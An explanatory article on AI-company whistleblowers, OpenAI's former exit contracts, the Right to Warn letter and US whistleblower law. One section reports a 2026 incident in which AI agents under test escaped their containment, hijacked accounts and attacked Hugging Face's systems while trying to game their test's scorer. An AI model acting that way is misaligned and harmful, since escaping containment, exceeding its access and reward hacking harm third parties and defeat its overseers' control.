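# Whistleblower reports at AI companies and their use as political leverage

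## What counts as a whistleblower report at an AI company?

A whistleblower report is a current or former worker's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger at their employer, made to someone who might act on it. Since 2024, employees of companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made such reports about rushed safety tests, weak security, contracts that kept staff silent, and the possibility that people will lose control of the technology. Some wrote to executives or regulators, while others went to journalists or directly to the public. Lawmakers and campaigners have cited the reports to press for investigations and new laws, mostly in the United States.

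In public debate the word "whistleblower" is loose. In law it is narrow, and several of the AI disputes turn on the difference.

### Reports, protected disclosures and leaks

The Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers, defines whistleblowing broadly. Its *What is a Whistleblower?* counts disclosures to lawmakers, regulators, the media and watchdog groups, as long as the person disclosing reasonably believes the information and the concern is serious.

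A protected disclosure is a report that a statute shields from retaliation because of who made it, what it says and who received it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the state governor's request, describes two usual conditions for protection under existing law: the law must cover the topic, and the whistleblower must follow the established reporting procedure. Protections also tend to be weaker for private employees than for government employees, and private companies build most frontier models. An engineer who tells a reporter that a model is dangerous may therefore have no legal protection, even if the claim is true and the disclosure serves the public.

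A leak occurs when someone passes confidential information outside a company without permission. Some leaks are also protected disclosures. An employee who sends internal test results to a federal agency has leaked them, but a statute may still protect the disclosure. Publishing an opinion about the company's direction is not a leak if it contains no internal facts.

Retaliation is dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming a worker because they made a protected disclosure. An employer accused of retaliation can therefore argue that the worker made no protected disclosure, or that it had another reason for its action.

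Politicians and headline writers usually call people whistleblowers before these questions are settled. On 1 October 2026, the day news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, gave Common Dreams the title of its article, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). By the end of the month, Casar and 19 colleagues were writing more carefully of "apparent whistleblowers". Nobody has publicly established what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot say whether a statute covered it.

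The label is used even more broadly for Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower. In the interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what competitive pressure would lead to. His warning is a report of danger in the broad sense, a forecast by someone well placed to make one. A law that covers only reports of lawbreaking would not cover it.

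### The Hugging Face incident

Several of the disputes of 2026 grew out of one event. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the closed environment meant to contain them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself over a long period.) OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, without the safeguards it applies to its public products, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

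Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two models took part in the attack: an internal research prototype, which led it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it announced this on 21 July. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes a statement in which chief executive Sam Altman called the attack a "significant security incident".

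OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request. They counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* lists two earlier signs from OpenAI's own account: an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

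Within days of OpenAI's admission, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter saying that society might need the option to buy time, and on 31 July a group of watchdog organisations called on Congress to investigate, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). NPR reported that the incident also contributed to Coxon's resignation, and that two of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed had helped investigate it (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, on KJZZ's website).

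### Five kinds of report

Reports from AI companies have taken five main forms, which differ most in who hears them first.

- A complaint to a regulator. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, as Whistleblower Network News noted. Agency officials hear such a complaint first, and the public may never hear it.
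- An internal warning. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Managers hear this kind first, and often nobody else does.
- An open letter. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The companies, the press and the public all read it at once.
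- A public resignation. Coxon announced his on the social platform X, where the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press.
- An anonymous account to a journalist. The two OpenAI employees who had written the emails described them to The New York Times. A reporter hears this kind first and can ask for documents before publishing; the Times saw the messages.

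One concern can take more than one of these forms, as the emails about testing did. This is common in other industries too. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and traced each from the first report to the last. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the last ones went outside. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, with the range reflecting unclear cases, and the episode damaged the careers of roughly half.

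These numbers are a rough guide at best. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, before the AI disputes began, and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker point out that their lists favour famous cases and leave out people who reported without success or kept quiet. Only 13% of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, which probably reflects who becomes famous more than how whistleblowers behave in general. They have more confidence in the shift from internal to external reporting, because a separate study found the same thing.

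### Why insiders matter

Much of what people want to know about frontier AI concerns unreleased models. The prototype that led the Hugging Face attack was one of these, and no outsider could have tested it beforehand. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning. But they had this access because OpenAI offered it, and OpenAI limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July.

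Outsiders can uncover some incidents themselves. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller described evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond the company's description. In some other incidents, OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part only after third parties had reported it publicly. These researchers could find the traces that the agents left on other people's computers, but not who inside OpenAI had raised an alarm or what executives had replied. That information came from the two employees, through *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story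 reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next.

Few rules require AI companies to disclose safety risks or incidents. According to the 2024 open letter, the companies had only weak obligations to share information about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. Loss of control over a model counts when it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained, so an escape that hurts nobody does not qualify on that ground.

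The public cannot use records requests to obtain the reports the state does receive, CalMatters (2025) reported; legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets redacted. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models, and those are confidential too, according to the bill text on the law firm Sidley's site. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

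The other difficulty is that many dangerous practices are legal. No American law forbids a company from testing a powerful model with little monitoring because a launch date is near, and whistleblower statutes for private employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face incident and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any current law would have protected that person. The three are campaigning for a stronger statute, but the signatories of the open letter complained of the same gap two years earlier.

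Whether the reported conduct broke a rule also affects where reports go. A regulator can do little with a warning about conduct that breaks no rule, but a legislator or a journalist can still use it. This is probably one reason so many AI reports have ended up in politics.

### From a report to political leverage

Political leverage is the added power that citing an insider's report gives a person or group to demand something of a company or government. It usually builds in four steps.

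1. An insider discloses something, in any of the five forms.
2. An intermediary takes it up. This may be a journalist, a lawyer, a campaign group or a member of a legislature.
3. Someone cites the report in a demand, which may be for answers, documents, a new law, a court order or votes.
4. The company or government responds. It may comply, refuse, dispute the facts or answer only in part.

In OpenAI's case, the employees sent their warnings about testing to executives, who replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The New York Times published the employees' account in late September 2026. OpenAI told the paper that it took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and needed to improve its security faster. Constantin reported that Casar and his colleagues cited the story in a 29 October letter to Altman, which had 11 sets of questions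 and a deadline of 13 November.

Before the employees' account appeared, Casar had sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic with a deadline of 15 September. In them, he called the companies' unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning", according to the Office of Congressman Greg Casar. The employees' account gave him something more specific to ask about, and the lawmakers could now point out that OpenAI's 31 August reply to one of his letters had not mentioned the warnings.

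No one has to answer such a letter. In August, The Next Web counted two Senate letters and three House letters to AI companies about the summer's incidents, along with a request for a committee briefing. It found no hearings, subpoenas or new rules.

The steps can also happen almost at once. Coxon reached the public without a newspaper, and within a day Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had endorsed his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Sanders had already written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to tell them to pause, so the resignation gave him new support for an existing demand.

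## How did exit contracts keep OpenAI staff quiet, and what ended them?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Anyone who signed gave up the right to raise concerns in a critical open letter or resignation statement. Whistleblowers later argued to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the contracts also obstructed complaints to regulators.

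### How the exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May 2024. The agreement combined a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids revealing specified information, with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it is true or based on public facts. Signers could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage of the article that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was satisfied or bound by contract.

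Five days later, a second Vox article used hundreds of pages of leaked documents to show how OpenAI obtained the signatures.

1. Employees often received most of their pay as equity. OpenAI was a private company, so they could usually turn equity into money only at a "tender offer", an occasion when the company lets staff and former staff sell.
2. When someone left, OpenAI sent a letter requiring them to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the part they had already earned. The release contained the non-disparagement clause.
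3. The real deadline could be much shorter. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".
4. One former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat: he would be shut out of future tender offers. He would still own the equity, but might never be able to sell it.

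OpenAI's authority for this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed its equity. These documents allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and to decide who could sell in a tender offer.

Companies often ask departing staff to sign an agreement, but they usually pay extra severance in return. OpenAI offered staff only the equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

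Beth Barnes, who signed an exit agreement on leaving OpenAI and later worked at METR, wrote in 2024 that recent legal advice suggested the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Barnes had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected any decision. But most of the former employees in Vox's account gave in to the pressure, and a week gave them little time to find a lawyer who could say whether the contract was void.

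### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly while trying to build AI systems generally smarter than humans. In a statement that June, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, he said OpenAI's papers and messages had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign the papers. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

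TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million. In a forum thread started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo was unsure how to value it but guessed it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him without charge, wrote that OpenAI had restored it, while OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's. The accounts may differ because Kokotajlo left in April, so his 60 days to sign had probably not run out when OpenAI changed its policy in late May. But when he refused to sign, he had good reason to think he had lost the money.

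After refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but could not publish its internal information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired, also refused to sign the exit papers. By his account, OpenAI offered him nearly $1 million in unvested equity if he signed, which is closer to an ordinary severance deal.

### OpenAI's reversal

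Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first article. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity but said OpenAI had never used it. He wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said the company had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and invited anyone worried about an old agreement to contact him.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. That would have been April, the month Kokotajlo resigned. It is unclear whether his refusal prompted the review.

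The documents in Vox's second article made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether this contradicted Altman's statement. The signatures prove that Altman approved documents containing the powers, but not that he had read those passages or knew how his staff were using them. In 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, alleged in federal court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025).

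In a 23 May memo to former employees, seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. The company also said it would remove such clauses from its standard exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

The release covered a majority of former staff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), but excluded anyone whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Some emails released people from the clause, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was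 uncertain. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received a release but thought he was still forbidden to mention that the clause had existed, and stayed silent until the company gave him permission.

In practice, most former employees were probably free to speak. Piper had spoken to about half a dozen of them before the release, and all later confirmed that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and not received the email.

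The publicity seems at least to have turned a gradual, private correction into a fast and broad one within six days. OpenAI says it was already fixing the problem before the press coverage, and that may be true. But that spring an OpenAI representative was still telling a departing employee that they had seven days to sign, and on 18 May Altman was still inviting people to write to him individually. OpenAI issued the general release only after Vox had obtained the signed documents.

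Equity sales and confidentiality agreements still put pressure on former staff. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell equity at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change, which is weaker than a promise. CNBC later found at least two tender offers in which former staff could sell no more than $2 million, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. The confidentiality agreements also stayed in force. Barnes thought these had always done more to suppress criticism because they cover anything a person learned on the inside, so a non-disparagement clause matters mainly to someone whose criticism rests on public information.

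### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo, 13 insiders asked for protection against those other pressures in a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, but all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

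The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" and so leave out many AI risks. Because of confidentiality agreements, they said, employees could raise a lawful but dangerous practice only with the company responsible for it. Jacob Hilton, a signatory, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary plan for testing dangerous capabilities. If managers left too little time for the tests, they would break a public promise but possibly no law, and the public would have no good way of finding out.

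The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those three bodies, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
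- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle, and the argument was over the fourth. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, accepted that whistleblower protections should exist but thought this one would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that leaked details of frontier models could be dangerous, and that AI companies had long let their staff worry about catastrophe in public on the understanding that they kept company secrets. He also argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if any of them might later go public.

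Achiam's description is broader than the letter's text. The signatories agreed that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The letter does not specify who decides whether a process has failed, so in practice it would be the employee. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed the point about meetings, saying colleagues there had included her in launch discussions knowing that her concerns could delay the product. Even thezvi, who was scathing about OpenAI's conduct, thought the fourth principle went too far, though he wanted companies at least not to sue people who raise an alarm.

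OpenAI did not adopt the principles in its reply. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee that included Altman. A company hotline would not by itself satisfy the second principle, which also requires a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

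### The complaint to the SEC

The open letter asked for voluntary promises. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, arguing that the old contracts had broken an existing law. They had recently filed a formal complaint with the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley's office made the letter public, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

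Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged defects in the agreements:

1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements contained violations.
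4. Employees gave up the right to payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Vox's documents are independent evidence of the secrecy and the ban on criticism. The main public evidence for the consent requirement and the waiver of payments is the lawyers' description of exhibits they gave the SEC.

The rule at issue is Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. According to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client.

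The rule applies to any "person," including private companies such as OpenAI. In September 2023, the SEC (2023) announced settled charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Twenty-two former employees had signed separation agreements that let them complain to government agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so. NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes Monolith as the first private company, other than brokers and investment advisers, to be charged under the rule.

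The lawyer Keith Paul Bishop observes in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that the wording could seemingly apply to anyone, and questions whether the SEC's power goes that far. Monolith settled, so no court ruled on the point in its case. OpenAI would be a less extreme test than "any person", since it had investors and paid its staff in equity.

The rule is also limited to communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so a warning that a model is dangerous would not be protected on that ground alone.

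### Why a corrected contract can still cost money

OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clauses and apologised by the time the lawyers wrote, but they still asked for fines and cited earlier cases in support.

The oldest case involved KBR, an engineering company in Houston. KBR made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined or fired if they discussed the matter outside the company without its lawyers' approval. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) reports no apparent instance of KBR stopping anyone from contacting the agency. KBR voluntarily changed the wording but still paid $130,000. The case is the closest match for the second defect alleged in the complaint, the need for company consent.

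For the third defect, secrecy about the agreement itself, the lawyers relied on the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan Securities. Between March 2020 and July 2023, the firm regularly asked retail clients who received more than $1,000 in a credit or settlement to keep the matter confidential. The clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it on their own. The firm paid $18 million and had stopped the practice by the time the case ended, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

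Both outcomes follow from the wording of the rule, which forbids "any action to impede". On the SEC's reading, a company breaks it by presenting someone with the restriction, because a person who believes the restriction may never report anything. Deleting the clause later cannot undo its effect on people who have already stayed silent. For the same reason, OpenAI's statement that it never took back anyone's equity would not be a complete defence. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* describes action against seven public companies on the same basis, for agreements that merely had the potential to discourage whistleblowers.

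In a newer and even closer case, the sportswear retailer Foot Locker had about 148 departing employees sign away their right to SEC rewards in exchange for severance. It began removing the clause in March 2024, before the SEC had contacted it, but missed some templates until June. The SEC knew of nobody the clause had deterred, but still ordered the company to pay $148,000 (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026).

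Correcting a contract can still reduce the penalty. The SEC took Foot Locker's prompt cooperation into account, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that the company's penalty works out to $1,000 per agreement, far below many earlier penalties. J.P. Morgan's penalty came to at least $18,000 for each of its "hundreds" of clients. At Foot Locker's rate, even 1,000 signed OpenAI agreements would bring a penalty of $1 million, a trivial sum for a company valued at about $80 billion in May 2024. An SEC order against OpenAI might have mattered more for its other effects, such as an official finding that the contracts were illegal.

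### What became of the complaint

No SEC charge, order or settlement involving OpenAI over these agreements has turned up. The agency usually investigates in private and can close a case without announcing it, so it may or may not have looked into the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how each had ended, and requested answers by 15 August 2024.

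The SEC has changed leadership since then but still enforces the rule. Foot Locker was the first case of its kind under the current chair, Paul Atkins, and Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) treats it as a sign of continuity with Gensler's policy. A complaint about an AI company's contracts could therefore still succeed, though probably for less money than the complainants had in mind in 2024.

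No reports from 2025 or 2026 have turned up of another AI company requiring staff to promise silence to keep their vested equity. One accuser, relying on private information, said Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money for a secret promise never to criticise it, but knew of no case in which it had withheld vested equity. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he had signed the Right to Warn letter partly to make clear that it was aimed at every frontier company. He said he had no particular complaint against his own employer.

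The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such clauses exist. OpenAI's provision dated from 2019 and barred signers from mentioning the agreement, and the public did not learn of it for about five years.

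## When does general US whistleblower law protect an AI employee?

An employee who never agreed to stay silent can still lose their job for speaking out. US employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and general whistleblower laws protect employees only in a fairly narrow set of cases. These laws mostly cover people who report suspected lawbreaking to a manager or a government body, and rarely cover those who warn of a danger that breaks no law or who take a concern to a journalist.

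No single federal law covers all whistleblowers, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but it does not cover employees of private companies. The Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. A government scientist who tests an AI model may therefore be protected for a warning that the engineer who built the model could not safely give.

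Company staff have to rely on a patchwork of other laws.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of companies with SEC-registered securities, and of their consolidated subsidiaries | Fraud, or violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses |
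| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC, at listed or private companies | Violations of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees, but generally not contractors | Violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, public bodies holding an inquiry | Reinstatement, damages, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
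| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Violations of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no job protection |

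### Reports of securities violations

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is mainly about fraud, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Employees must reasonably believe that a violation occurred, but they don't have to be right. They must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation, or of learning about it, according to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. If the department doesn't make a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, they can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

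The Dodd-Frank Act offers whistleblowers more money and more time to sue. They generally have six years, and they can also receive at least 10 percent of the money the SEC collects if their information leads to a successful case, according to the law's text on GovInfo, the federal publishing site. But the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects whistleblowers only if they have reported a violation to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

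Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* explains that someone who complains only to a manager can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, but that law does not normally apply to private companies. An employee of a private AI company who told only their boss about suspected securities fraud would therefore have to look to state law. The anonymous OpenAI staff who complained to the SEC in 2024 were probably in a better position, since Dodd-Frank does not require the employer to be listed.

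### Illegal conduct and dangerous conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's law matters most to their staff. It covers reports about violations of almost any statute or regulation, not only financial ones, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking one. Employees who report a danger without reason to think it illegal are therefore not protected. The Right to Warn signatories complained about this, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats it as a particular weakness for AI.

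The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring of models in testing, for example, could rely on the general California law only if they could point to a law they reasonably thought the company was violating. It would not be enough to show that the tests were reckless, or even that the Hugging Face incident later proved the employees right.

New York's law would give them a better argument because it also protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*. It protects employees who object to such a practice or refuse to take part in it, too. The warning would still have to be specific. A memo explaining how a particular test could let an agent attack a hospital's computers might qualify, but a general forecast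 that AI will escape human control probably would not.

Before going to a public body, a New York employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This isn't required if, for example, there is an imminent and serious danger, or the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). LawAI notes that California's law doesn't cover contractors, although one who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that they are an employee. New York's law expressly covers individual contractors.

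An employee can sometimes gain protection by connecting a danger to a legal duty. Breaking a voluntary safety promise might not be illegal in itself, but lying to investors about it could be. California's SB 53 has turned some safety commitments into legal duties, so employees can now report breaches of them under general whistleblower law as well.

### Why journalists and outside researchers are riskier

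None of these laws lists journalists or private research groups among the people who can receive a protected report. An engineer who shows the SEC evidence of fraud may have protection, but these laws generally don't protect one who gives the same evidence to a newspaper or to METR, even if an outside researcher would understand it better than the agency does.

The laws differ on reports to legislators. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to any member of Congress, and New York's law covers reports to members of Congress and state legislatures, and to their staff. California's law refers to government agencies and to public bodies conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, so it is less clear whether it protects an employee who privately approaches one member of Congress before any inquiry has begun.

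A company can also sue an employee who discloses its trade secrets, which may include training methods and internal test results. Federal law, in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) as reproduced by GovInfo, gives immunity from such claims for some disclosures. The employee can disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it from the public.

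The immunity does not cover a published article or a confidential warning about a practice that the employee knows to be legal. It also does not excuse breaking into a restricted system to get the information.

Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts or refer staff to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company can still sue an employee who did not receive this notice, but it cannot recover extra damages or its lawyers' fees.

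Immunity from a trade-secret claim does not protect an employee from dismissal. California's law has an exception for employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, according to the text on FindLaw. An engineer who sends secret model details to a state agency might therefore be safe from a trade-secret lawsuit but have trouble using section 1102.5 to get their job back. It is safer to consult a lawyer first, which the immunity allows, and to disclose only what the report needs.

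A practical reason to favour reports to officials is that an agency can check a claim without publishing the secret. But an employee who has good reason to distrust the agency, or whose warning the agency has no power to act on, has nowhere else to go with the same protection.

### How an employee proves retaliation

A retaliation case usually has four parts, and the employee has to establish each of them:

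1. They made a protected disclosure.
2. The employer knew about it. California's law also applies when the employer only believed that the employee had reported something, or might do so.
3. The employer then harmed them.
4. The disclosure contributed to the employer's decision.

Anonymity can protect an employee from retaliation, but if the company guesses who they are, the employee may struggle to prove that it knew. It is also often hard to prove that the report caused the retaliation, because employers rarely admit to retaliating. Courts look at circumstantial evidence, especially how soon the harm followed the report. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected disclosure, according to the legal guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. The employer can rebut this presumption.

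Wallen Lawson's dispute with the paint maker PPG shows why the burden of proof matters. Lawson stocked and promoted PPG's paints in hardware stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that the stores would sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG eventually told the supervisor to stop. Some months later it fired Lawson, who had missed sales targets and received poor evaluations.

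The federal trial court used a test from discrimination law that requires an employee to prove that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. Lawson could not do that, and lost without a trial. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, the California Supreme Court explained that this was the wrong test (Kruger, 2022). Under California's statute, the employee has to show that whistleblowing was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the employer's action against them. If the employee does so, the employer has to show that it had legitimate grounds unrelated to the whistleblowing and would have acted on them regardless. It needs "clear and convincing evidence" of this, a higher standard than the employee has to meet.

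The two tests differ most when an employer has mixed motives. PPG could have fired Lawson partly because his results really were poor and partly because he complained. Under the discrimination test, the poor results might be enough to defeat his claim, whereas the California test requires PPG to show that it would have fired him for those results alone.

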